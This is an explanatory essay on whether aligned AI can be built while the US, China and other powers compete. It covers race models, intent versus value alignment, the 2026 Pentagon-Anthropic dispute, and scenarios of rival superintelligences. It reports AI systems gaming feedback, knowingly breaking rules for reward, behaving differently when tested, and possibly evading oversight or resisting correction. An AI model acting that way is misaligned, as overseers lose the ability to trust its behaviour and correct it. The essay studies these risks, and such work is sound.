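# Whether aligned AI can be built while rival great powers remain

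## The question and the argument behind it

AI alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals that people intend. The definition leaves open which people. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists developers, users, particular communities and society as a whole. A system can serve one of these faithfully while working against another. One argument holds that nobody can build very capable AI that is also aligned while the United States, China and other strong states compete to have it first, so the politics between them would have to change first.

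The engineering problem arises because developers train goals into these systems rather than writing them in by hand. They score what a system does and adjust it towards whatever scores higher, but the score can be a poor measure of what they wanted. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human raters that they were correct, but no better at being correct. A system can also draw the wrong lesson from good examples. *A Race to Extinction*, a 2023 essay in Harvard International Review, imagines a machine that is trained to pick strawberries but learns to pick the nearest red object. It works well until someone uses it in a field with red peppers, where it picks the peppers too.

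Such faults are mostly a nuisance in a weak system, but a more capable system can do more damage with the same fault, and its faults are harder to find. Bengio and colleagues report early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit loopholes in the feedback they get. They add that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. They cite the August 2026 investigations of a hacking incident that involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

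These writers worry most about loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop the AI systems that shape their future. Bengio and colleagues say this requires systems that can evade oversight and carry out long plans, that tend to use those abilities against human control, and that people have deployed in settings where they can do so. Even without malice, a system could do enormous harm as a side effect, for example by using up resources that people need. The concern is greatest for superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Experts disagree widely about the odds, with some finding loss of control implausible and others considering human extinction a real possibility. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, forty percent of AI researchers gave at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

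### Who is competing

A great power is a state able to pursue its interests worldwide against the will of most others. The two that matter in AI are the United States and China. A race here means a contest in which each side speeds up because it fears the other will get there first. Two countries that develop AI quickly for their own commercial reasons are not racing in this sense, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing.

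At the end of 2026, companies build the most capable AI systems. According to Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, the frontier is largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In China, dozens of firms make competitive models, including Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund's side project. Even Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a strong model in June 2026 that it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. Any scheme for slowing China down would have to reach all of these firms, and withholding American chips might not be enough to do that.

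Chinese developers are some months behind American ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to fourteen. The gap looks smaller for open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them. Epoch AI puts their average lag behind closed frontier models at four months since January 2026. Chris McGuire, interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, says Moonshot's Kimi K3 was probably both the best open-weight model and the most capable Chinese model in July.

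Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, raises the possibility of a nine-month gap between US and Chinese models. The pressures on Chinese labs include export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, compares performance instead and puts the difference at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. These figures need not conflict, because a few points on a test can take many months to gain.

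States matter even if companies build the AI, because a government can slow, license or commandeer the firms on its territory, and no one has that power over governments. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers the objection that companies, not states, are the builders in the American case. The US government already buys AI for military use, through awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million, and it may become much more closely involved with the companies. In *The Three Filters*, Alex Amadori of the campaign group ControlAI goes further and confidently predicts that no private firm will finish a superintelligence project and keep the result, because its own government will take the project over first or a foreign one will steal it. The case for focusing on states doesn't depend on that forecast.

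### The argument in numbered premises

The argument circulates in many versions, and few people set it out step by step. Put plainly, it has three premises.

1. Very capable AI is safe only if its makers invest enough in alignment.
2. Rivals who race for it each invest less than enough.
3. Great powers will race as long as they remain rivals.

Therefore aligned AI requires that someone end the great powers or bind them. Call this the incompatibility argument.

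Premise 1 rests on the claim, which Rendall and colleagues state directly, that developing highly capable AI without regard for safety is faster and easier than developing it safely. Safety requires money, computing power and skilled staff. It also takes time, because some faults show up only when people study a system for a while before building the next one. The 2023 Harvard International Review essay made time its central concern, arguing that faster progress leaves less of it for learning how to align AI.

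Premise 2 is that competition reduces that investment. Amadori describes this as happening in small steps. Each cut in safety work probably won't decide between success and catastrophe, and it gains a little speed, so each competitor has a reason to make it. They stop cutting only when even the least careful of them thinks the danger is too great, and Amadori sees no reason to expect that point to be safe. Commercial incentives produce some safety, but only enough to make a product usable. Software engineers, for example, will reject an AI that cheats on every task but accept one whose cheating they can usually catch.

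The pressures grow between states. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to take time and resources from safety research, encourage secrecy and make it much harder for the two countries to work on safety together. Bengio and colleagues are more cautious, saying that countries may face a trade-off between advancing their own AI and taking safety measures that slow it down, particularly if they think others are not taking comparable measures.

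This premise has a gap. Game-theoretic treatments, such as the one in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), conclude that rivals settle on less alignment work than would be best for everyone, but that amount could still be enough. A driver who goes somewhat faster than is ideal for other road users usually still gets home. Showing that rivals would do too little requires knowing how much alignment work is needed, which the models do not establish.

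The political part of the argument depends on premise 3, and the case for that premise starts with how much a country could gain from leading in AI. Amadori thinks a large lead would let its holder take over every other country with little loss or risk, and a government that believed this could hardly let a rival get there first. Inside a country, a regulator can stop firms from undercutting one another on safety, but Rendall and colleagues note that this is much harder beyond a state's borders. They also point out that the least cautious party may determine the outcome for everyone, so restraint by most competitors might not be enough.

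But two states can be rivals over trade, territory and influence and still hold back from racing on one technology, if each thinks that hurrying would hurt it as well. Rendall and colleagues observe that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of a superintelligence. They recall that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Premise 3 could still be true, but it is a prediction about how particular governments will behave, so evidence can count against it.

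### A second route to the same conclusion

If engineers build a state a superintelligence that does exactly what it is told, the first argument fails, because aligned AI would exist while the great powers remain. A second argument is that, even then, an AI aligned to one power would not be aligned to humanity.

Rendall and colleagues write that states and their leaders will probably demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* adds a technical reason to expect them to get it. AI that follows instructions (intent alignment) is probably easier to build than AI with good values of its own (value alignment), and the people in charge somewhat prefer their own values to other people's. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* extends the worry to democracies. It argues that free government depends on a balance of power in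 which no single bad actor can do too much damage, and that whoever commands a superintelligence can defeat any opposition. In its example, the head of a superintelligence programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, decides to seize power, and the army would lose if the president ordered it to capture the data centres.

This route does not depend on a race or a shortage of safety funding, so spending more on alignment would not address it. It also fits the conclusion less well than the first route does. If the problem is that one party holds overwhelming power, removing rivals until a single state remains would make it worse. Amadori fears that outcome, a "singleton", meaning a world with one highest decision-maker that nobody can dislodge. A company or small group in control of a superintelligence would raise the same problem as a state.

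*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) argues that humanity is not a coherent agent with one set of goals to which anybody could align a machine, and cites wars and trade disputes as evidence. If that is right, AI built by a great power will favour some people over others, but so will AI built by whatever replaces the great powers, because somebody would still have to choose whose goals count.

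### Three strengths of the conclusion

"End or bind" covers claims of very different weight, and people who argue about the question often defend one and attack another.

The strongest claim is that no one can build aligned AI until the great powers are broken up or replaced by a higher authority. Defending it requires showing that no arrangement among surviving great powers could hold. A more moderate claim is that the powers may remain but must accept constraints on this one technology, with some way to check that each side complies. This requires showing only that rivals will not hold back on their own. The weakest claim is that great-power rivalry makes aligned AI harder to achieve. Any real loss of safety work through competition would support it, and it could be true even if aligned AI is achieved in a world much like the present one.

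The writers who worry most about a race mainly defend the two milder claims. Amadori wants enough global coordination to stop or slow progress towards superintelligence, with all parties supervising any later attempt to build it. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to work on safety, alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race that China may not yet have joined. Neither proposal requires dismantling any state. The dismantling claim therefore needs a further premise, that powers of this size cannot reliably make binding commitments, which premises 1 to 3 do not provide.

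### Why the difficulty of alignment matters so much

How much any of this matters depends on *n*, the unknown amount of alignment work that safe superintelligence needs. Let *r* be the amount that developers do while their countries race, and *c* the larger amount they would do if the countries held back together.

If *n* is smaller than *r*, alignment is easy enough that even hurried developers manage it. Racing then does little harm through misalignment, and premise 2 is false, because rivals invest less than they might but still enough. The second route and the risk of war remain. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the raw power that superintelligence confers, whether or not anyone loses control of it.

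If *n* is larger than *c*, or if no amount of work would be enough, more funding and a slower pace cannot make the project succeed, and the only thing that helps is not building the AI. Great powers still matter in this case, but now because each has to be confident that the other is not building in secret. Even an agreement between the two might not last, since Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually make it possible to build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware.

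In the middle case, where *n* is more than *r* but no more than *c*, the outcome depends on how much time and money politics allows, and the incompatibility argument is strongest.

Bengio and colleagues say it remains unclear whether existing research directions will suffice as systems grow more capable. Amadori thinks alignment is probably very hard, and adds that alignment work also makes AI more capable. Training on human feedback made models better behaved but also more useful, and the models that followed were more liable to do dangerous things. If that holds generally, part of any safety budget speeds up AI development, and *n* rises as people spend. This seems too strong as a law about all alignment research, but it is a reasonable warning against treating safety money as a simple remedy.

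China's lag gives a rough scale for the middle case. An American developer that stopped to work on alignment would have about seven months, on Epoch AI's average, before Chinese models drew level, assuming Chinese developers kept going at the same pace. Rivalry with China therefore need not prevent the missing work if it takes three months, but no lead on record is nearly long enough if it takes five years. The nearest competitors of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are each other, and the US government could slow all three down together.

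## Aligned to a state or aligned to everyone

Intent alignment means an AI does what the person or body in charge of it wants. Value alignment means it does what is good for people in general, even when whoever is in charge wants something else.

For most everyday work, it hardly matters whether an AI is intent-aligned or value-aligned. Either kind would help a hospital improve its staff rota, which would benefit patients too. The difference matters when whoever controls the AI wants something at other people's expense. A state with a rival often does, because it cares about its position relative to the rival as well as its own wealth. Suppose an embargo would make state A lose 1 unit of wealth and its rival B lose 5. The world would lose 6 units, but A would gain 4 relative to B. A government that cared mainly about the gap would order the embargo. An intent-aligned AI would help carry it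 out, while a value-aligned one would object or refuse.

"What the state wants" can also be unclear, since a president, a ministry, the courts and the voters may want different things. One reader of Seth Herd's essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* suggested avoiding this problem by telling an obedient AI to do the right thing. Herd answered that somebody would have to specify whom it should be right for, and that an AI only slightly more capable than people would often not know what the right thing was. So someone must decide whose instructions an intent-aligned AI follows, or whose good a value-aligned AI serves.

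The argument that intent alignment is not enough has three premises: states will build very capable AI or take it over, they will want it to serve them, and what serves one state in a contest can harm everyone else.

*AI Researchers Don't Understand the State* supports the first premise. It criticises the habit of picturing AI as a game between companies, with governments in the background. A company that built a safe superintelligence would still have to stop everyone else from releasing a dangerous one a month later. It would need control over every government on Earth to do that, and it is hard to see why governments would allow it. This argument is persuasive for AI that could overpower a state. For weaker systems, governments are still mostly customers, who normally have less control than an owner. A 2026 dispute between the US defence department and Anthropic tested how much control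 a very large customer has.

### What two governments have demanded

On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo setting out the AI strategy of the US defence department, which now also calls itself the Department of War (2026). He told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, so he may have meant agreement within the department, but the sentence comes in a passage about speed in a military AI race.

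Anthropic already supplied its model Claude to the military but wanted to exclude its use for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The company argued in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that mass surveillance of Americans violates fundamental rights, and that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, so using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. It supported all other lawful national security uses and said that, as far as it knew, the two exceptions had not affected any government mission.

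Months of negotiation failed. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Hegseth then had the company designated a supply-chain risk, which lets the government exclude a supplier from defence contracts over dangers such as spying or sabotage. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reproduces an April order in which three appeals judges called Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses by contract the "impetus". The department cancelled its contracts with the company.

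The government had a serious argument. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post carried by Fox News that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". No one elected Anthropic, and a company that can veto what an elected government does with its weapons has power that many people would not want it to have. Anthropic partly agreed. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that the military should make operational decisions and that no private company should take part in them.

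Neither side was asking for AI aligned to everyone. One of Anthropic's exceptions protected only Americans from surveillance, and the other rested on current models being unreliable, so better models could remove the reason for it. The dispute was also about what a contract would permit, not what engineers train into a model. It is still good evidence for the second premise, because a democratic government wanted AI that it could use for anything its own law allowed and was willing to punish an important supplier to get it.

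China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other bodies issued the Measures in July 2023. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values". Article 4 forbids content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, and content that endangers national security or harms the country's image. It also protects users by requiring providers to prevent discrimination and respect privacy. The Measures don't govern AI that a company or institute develops without offering it to the public, and they don't specify what China's military may do with AI.

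The American memo removes limits on what the state may do with a model, while the Chinese rule restricts what models may tell citizens. But Hegseth also barred models with "ideological" tuning that interferes with truthful answers, and told officials to set benchmarks for objectivity. His order applies only to one department's purchases, whereas the Chinese rule covers every company that serves the public.

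### Two rivals with perfectly obedient AI

The third premise is easiest to examine if we assume the engineering problem is solved. In this scenario, two rival states, A and B, each have a superintelligence that does exactly what its government wants.

Herd thinks this situation could end in catastrophe. In his scenario, the AI can improve itself without human involvement and run automated factories. A government could order it to hide, build up its strength underground or in space, and design weapons the rival can't counter, and the first government to give that order would probably win.

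Fear alone could lead A to attack. Let peace be worth 1 to A, suffering a surprise attack 0, and launching one *s*. If A thinks B will attack with probability *p*, waiting is worth 1 − *p*, so attacking looks better whenever *p* is greater than 1 − *s*. That threshold is 10% if attacking would leave A almost as well off as peace (*s* = 0.9), and 70% if it would leave A in ruins (*s* = 0.3). B's government does the same calculation about A, and knows that A is doing it, which gives each side a further reason for suspicion.

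Herd calls this a Prisoner's dilemma, a game in which attacking is the better choice whatever the other side does. That is right only if *s* is greater than 1, meaning that A prefers conquest to peace. If *s* is below 1, A attacks only out of fear, and reassurance could prevent the war. Herd raises a more serious concern, that the worst leader is likely to move first, because a decent government will hesitate to order mass destruction and a ruthless one won't.

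Several readers doubted that attackers would have such an advantage. One pointed out that the victim would also have a superintelligence and could grow just as fast. Herd replied that an attacker can hide while it grows, and that releasing a lot of energy is easier than building something to withstand it, but he conceded that the real balance is unknown. Another reader thought early self-improving AI would need either a large, hard-to-hide cluster of chips or extremely precise manufacturing. Herd expected that obstacle to last ten years or less. He also cites Eli Tyre's argument that the danger requires a decisive weapon that favours the attacker or the more intelligent side, and that someone can build cheaply or secretly. Nobody knows whether such a weapon is possible, and one participant was astonished to find almost no literature on the question.

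Another objection is that Herd's premises conflict. If whoever attacks first wins, the first to have such an AI could also use it to stop anyone else from getting one, and there would be no dangerous standoff. Herd answered that attacking first and stopping others require the same capability but not the same willingness to use it, since a cautious government may wait until stopping others has become much bloodier. He later decided that the first group to have such an AI would probably act even at great risk, so the problem becomes what a winner does with its power.

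The two governments must also decide how much their AIs may do without asking. One reason to keep officers in charge of weapons today is that the machine may be wrong, as Anthropic argued. That reason disappears if the AI obeys perfectly. If B's system can launch an attack in seconds, A is at a disadvantage if its officer takes ten minutes to approve a response, so A removes the approval step, and B does the same when it notices. Both governments then depend on orders they wrote in advance for situations they could not foresee, and if those orders were foolish, an AI that understands them perfectly can still start a war.

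Parts of this are already under way, though with much weaker systems. One project in the Department of War's strategy develops AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. According to Fox News, the US military has confirmed using advanced AI tools in the Iran conflict and says that humans make the final decisions. The thought experiment suggests that keeping humans in that role will get harder as the other side's systems become faster.

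Herd describes two people who each refused to fire nuclear weapons when their instructions called for it. A perfectly obedient AI would have fired. One reader was less worried, noting that almost eighty years of conflicts had not led to nuclear escalation, so an attack on a data centre's software probably wouldn't either. But those years include the two refusals, so they don't show what would have happened with obedient AIs in those roles.

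Good advice might help. A reader observed that each government would have a superhuman adviser, which would warn it if fighting was likely to end in disaster for both sides, unless ordered to be quiet. Herd was not sure the advisers would have a better cooperative option to recommend. An honest adviser might also calculate that *p* had passed 1 − *s* and recommend an attack. Another suggestion was for the two countries to divide the gains from AI fairly. If both became vastly richer, peace would be worth more compared with conquest, which amounts to lowering *s*. Herd thought this could stabilise relations between a few states.

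He was much less hopeful about many holders. An obedient AI obeys whoever controls it, including a thief. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder has a 1% chance each year of ordering an all-out attack, independently of the others. The chance of getting through ten years without such an order is about 82% with two holders and under 1% with fifty.

The independence assumption is probably wrong, however. A reader argued that more holders also means more parties who would resist an aggressor, and that because states deal with one another repeatedly, an attacker has to reckon with everyone who is left. Herd granted that nuclear deterrence might get stronger as more states join. Extra holders add to deterrence only if they survive the first attack and can tell who made it, and a hidden AI that secretly builds its forces could prevent both. After the discussion, Herd concluded that people could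 survive a handful of such systems under a few governments, though not indefinitely.

So the third premise holds under particular conditions. Obedient AI in rival hands is very dangerous if attackers have a large advantage, states can prepare in secret and many parties hold the technology. If those conditions don't hold, the situation might be more like the nuclear standoff, which is frightening but has lasted for decades without a nuclear war. The scenario also assumes that each government can order whatever it likes, which real governments mostly can't.

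### Citizens, courts and allies

Anthropic's case gives some idea of how well domestic checks work. The company sued in two courts in March 2026 because the department had relied on two separate legal designations. *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (Press Rundown, 2026) reports that a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August, and that an appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argues that the full court will probably agree to, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

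Many people also objected. The docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs from 149 former judges, from former service secretaries and retired senior officers, and from employees of two Anthropic competitors, OpenAI and Google. The government faced limits on what it could do and had to defend itself in public.

The protection came late and was weakest on military questions. In April the appeals judges refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to Clearinghouse, they weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. In September the majority held that judging the risks of a new technology was part of Hegseth's job. Courts commonly defer to governments on national security, especially in wartime, so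 this check is likely to weaken as rivalry worsens. The government also had other suppliers. Amodei says news of a Pentagon deal with OpenAI came within hours of the action against Anthropic.

Domestic checks leave a larger gap for people abroad. American courts were deciding whether the department had exceeded its powers under American law and wronged an American company. The people with most to fear from military AI mostly live in other countries and can't vote in American elections. In China, where the courts answer to the Communist Party, domestic checks are even weaker.

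Allies can do something about this because they have their own interests and sometimes control things a great power needs. One participant in the discussion of Herd's essay noted that several countries each make essential tools for advanced chips that no one else produces. A government that relied on those tools would have some reason to listen to the countries that supply them. But allies may also side with that government in the rivalry and want many of the same weapons.

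### An AI that refuses some orders

Engineers could build some of the missing restraint into the AI by training it to follow its government's orders in general but refuse to help with a coup. It would, for example, decline to locate opposition leaders for arrest or to direct drones against a parliament. Such a system is mostly intent-aligned, with a small amount of value alignment added. Commercial models already have a mild version of this. In the discussion of *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, one writer notes that companies with closed models publicly favour AI that resists malicious use, which is a limited form of value alignment.

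Refusal can reduce correctability, meaning people's ability to change or stop a system that has gone wrong. An AI trained to disobey unlawful orders has to judge which orders are unlawful. If it judges badly, it may refuse a legitimate order, and if it also resists being changed, nobody can fix the mistake. The same discussion includes a broader argument against full value alignment, also based on correctability. Engineers might choose the wrong values, people disagree about which values are right, and technologies have unforeseen consequences, as when the industrial revolution led to climate change. If a system were permanently committed to one set of values, people would have no way to respond to these problems.

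A narrower kind of refusal avoids much of this problem. The AI could decline to take part in a coup while still letting people shut it down or retrain it. One proposal in the discussion, for an "artificial conscience" in AI systems, aims for something close to this, with values that are hard to alter in a system people can always switch off. Such an AI is much less dangerous if its judgement is poor, but a government that controls it could retrain it and give the order again. People already strip the safeguards from open-weight models without much loss of ability, and another participant saw no way to lock a conscience into hardware that a bad actor fully controls.

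Delay would still be useful, because retraining a model for a coup takes time and involves engineers, any of whom might object or talk to the press, whereas a perfectly obedient model would act as soon as it was ordered to. But a rule against unlawful seizures of power would not help much between states, because a war of aggression can be lawful under the attacker's own constitution, and a government can change its laws. An AI that also refused to harm foreigners would give better protection, but it is the kind a state with a dangerous rival would be least willing to deploy.

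### States as a precedent

People may already have experience of keeping a powerful agent in check, namely the state. *The state as a model for AI control and alignment* (Elsner, 2025) argues that we don't have to predict a superintelligence's behaviour from first principles, because states already combine many different intelligences to achieve things no individual could. States also have some of the problems that worry AI researchers. One is the principal-agent problem, which arises when someone acts on another's behalf but has different interests, as a minister and the voters may. Another is instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to want the same means, such as resources and their own survival.

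Elsner draws on two ideas about how people restrain states. One is the liberal principle of checks and balances, under which no single part of a government can act entirely alone. The other is the philosopher Hannah Arendt's concept of legitimacy, which helps explain how the wishes of a state's members limit what it does. A ruler needs soldiers to march and officials to sign papers, and if enough of them stop, the ruler's power collapses. Elsner suggests that similar constraints could apply to artificial systems, especially those made of many interacting agents.

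Comparing a superintelligence to a state is somewhat reassuring, because people have lived with states for thousands of years and have made many of them less dangerous to their own citizens. It is less reassuring about how states treat each other, since no higher authority restrains them. States have also done terrible harm, and they act slowly enough for people to see what is happening and organise against it, whereas a superintelligence might act too fast for that.

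AI could also weaken the restraints that Elsner describes. *The state as a model for AI control and alignment* warns in its abstract that advances in computing could destabilise the international order by reducing the number of decision-makers involved in what a state does. Arendt anticipated a version of this in *On Violence* (1970), where she argued that even a totalitarian ruler depends on human supporters, and that only robot soldiers could change that. A perfectly obedient AI with control of weapons would come close to such soldiers.

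Besides choosing between an AI that obeys and an AI that is good, governments can decide how many people must agree before an AI acts for the state. A launch order might need separate approval from the president, a military commander and a member of the legislature, with the AI trained not to act until it has all three. The AI would still be intent-aligned, but to an institution whose members can refuse. This rule makes a surprise attack harder to order and easier to discover in advance, which should reassure a rival that can verify the rule is in place. It also slows the state down, and a government that fears an attack within seconds will be tempted to drop it.

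## Why competitors spend less on safety

Most AI safety work requires a developer to give up some capability or time to make its system safe. Researchers call this loss the safety tax, or alignment tax. On the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, markovial and Dakara describe its extremes, which run from no tax, where nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, to a maximum tax, where an aligned system has lost all its performance. Competition reduces safety only if avoiding the tax gives a developer an advantage.

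*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* distinguishes between worse performance, the expense of the alignment work and the delay before release. A rich developer can absorb the expense fairly easily, but it can't use money to recover six months lost to delay.

The size of the tax varies from task to task. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) offers a way to calculate the performance part. Language models seem to represent many concepts as directions in a space of internal numbers. Young assumes that safety and each capability have such directions, and defines the tax rate for a capability as the squared cosine of the angle between the two. At a right angle the rate is zero. At 60 degrees it is 25%, and developers can still get about 87% of the possible safety gain without changing that capability. The tax can also be negative, because some changes improve both. Young expects accidental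 overlaps between safety and capability to shrink as models grow, while overlaps that come from the task itself remain. The theory's predictions still need to be tested, and it doesn't cover time or money.

The time that safety work takes may be increasing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that automating work keeps getting cheaper, while checking the results still takes scarce human time. If so, firms will save more and more by releasing systems unchecked.

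According to the EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano says that developers can find ways to pay the tax, or researchers can try to reduce it. The incompatibility argument is mostly about paying the tax, since it claims that rivals won't do so.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competitors would choose when *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.

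Complete safety always lowers a team's capability by one unit, so *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If *µ* is 2, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much as it would by moving up half the range of skill.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own level of safety.

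Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. The teams are all in the same position, so they choose the same safety level *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing raises its expected payoff by *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so the cut adds *εse*/*µ*. The cut also subtracts *ε*/*n*, because the team's own carelessness matters only if it wins. The two amounts are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero once *µ* reaches *en*.

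Teams have a stronger incentive to spend less on safety when they have more rivals. A team with four rivals will probably lose, so being careful benefits it less than it would benefit a team with one rival, while cutting corners improves its chances of winning by just as much.

If each team knows its own capability *x* but not the others', stronger teams are more careful and weaker teams take more risk. Each team's safety level is *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), capped at 1. For two teams with *e* = 1, this is *x*/2. When *µ* = 2, the stronger team's capability averages 4/3, so the winner's safety averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is one in three.

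If all capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the gap *Δ* between the best team and the runner-up. When the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing safety just below *s* − *Δ*, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − *Δ*. If it accepts defeat, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The leader stays ahead by lowering its safety to *s* = *Δ*/*e*, where overtaking is no longer worthwhile. It can therefore be completely safe only if it is far enough ahead.

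With *µ* = 2, the model of Armstrong and colleagues gives these risks of disaster:

| Competitors | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The zero in the first row is sensitive to changes in *µ*, because *µ* exactly equals *en* there. If *µ* were 1.5, the risk would be 25%.

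### Rivals, hostility and the price of safety

Going from two hostile teams to five raises the risk in every column, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. The exception they found is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 5, the risk is 3% for two teams and about 1.3% for five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others. Outside that case, breaking up a great power would add to the danger if its successors kept competing to build AI.

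Hostility matters about as much as the number of teams. With five teams and no information, halving hostility (*e*) from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models races between states and reaches a compatible result. If the competitors are only moderately adversarial, the one behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

The 2013 model holds the safety tax fixed. If complete safety reduced capability by only half a unit, differences in skill would matter twice as much relative to the tax, which is equivalent to doubling *µ*. For five hostile teams with no information, the risk would again fall from 60% to 20%. In this case, engineering that halves the tax would therefore reduce risk as much as diplomacy that halves the hostility. Real precautions also differ in how much they reduce capability, and developers have little reason to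 drop those that reduce it only slightly or make a product better.

The range of *e* is also questionable. It stops at 1, so the model excludes fanatics who would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. But even *e* = 1 is extreme for a government, since it means considering a loss as bad as a catastrophe that might kill everyone. If leaders think the catastrophe is ten times worse than losing, *e* is 0.1, and the risk for two teams with public information falls from 42% to about 5%. The argument that a race would be dangerous therefore depends heavily on whether governments fear disaster more than defeat.

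### When information helps

The most surprising result in the 2013 model is that knowing teams' capabilities can increase the risk. A team that learns it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that learns its rival is close spends less on safety. The risk is never higher when teams know no one's capability, including their own, than when each team knows only its own (private information) or all teams know everyone's (public information). Which of the latter two is riskier can vary. For two teams with *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 1, the risk is 56% with private information and 42% with public information.

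*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) revised this finding by adding luck. In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, but real research is less predictable. The revised model has two states and a number *m*, called decisiveness, that sets how reliably the state in the lead wins. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 73% of the time when *m* is 5 and 98% when *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 version.

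If states publish their capabilities, they may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety to win. Close rivals gain less from cutting safety when luck decides much of the outcome. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with enmity of 0.9, public information is safer than private information when *m* is below about 6 and riskier when it is above. Ignorance is still at least as safe as private information, but governments can hardly avoid learning how good their own researchers are.

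They expect decisiveness to be low early in a field, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when a technology is an iteration of an existing one. It's hard to say which describes AI. Each new model resembles the last, which suggests high decisiveness, but nobody has built a superintelligence and the route there may be surprising.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the danger of secrecy. The Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles quickly. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might well have prevented some of this buildup. But the example is stronger evidence about speed than about safety, because it doesn't show which precautions the Americans gave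 up.

In both of these models, competitors choose their level of safety once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, instead let two firms change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Each firm can then hold back as long as the other does, and speed up if the other cheats. Fudenberg and Koh find that this restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

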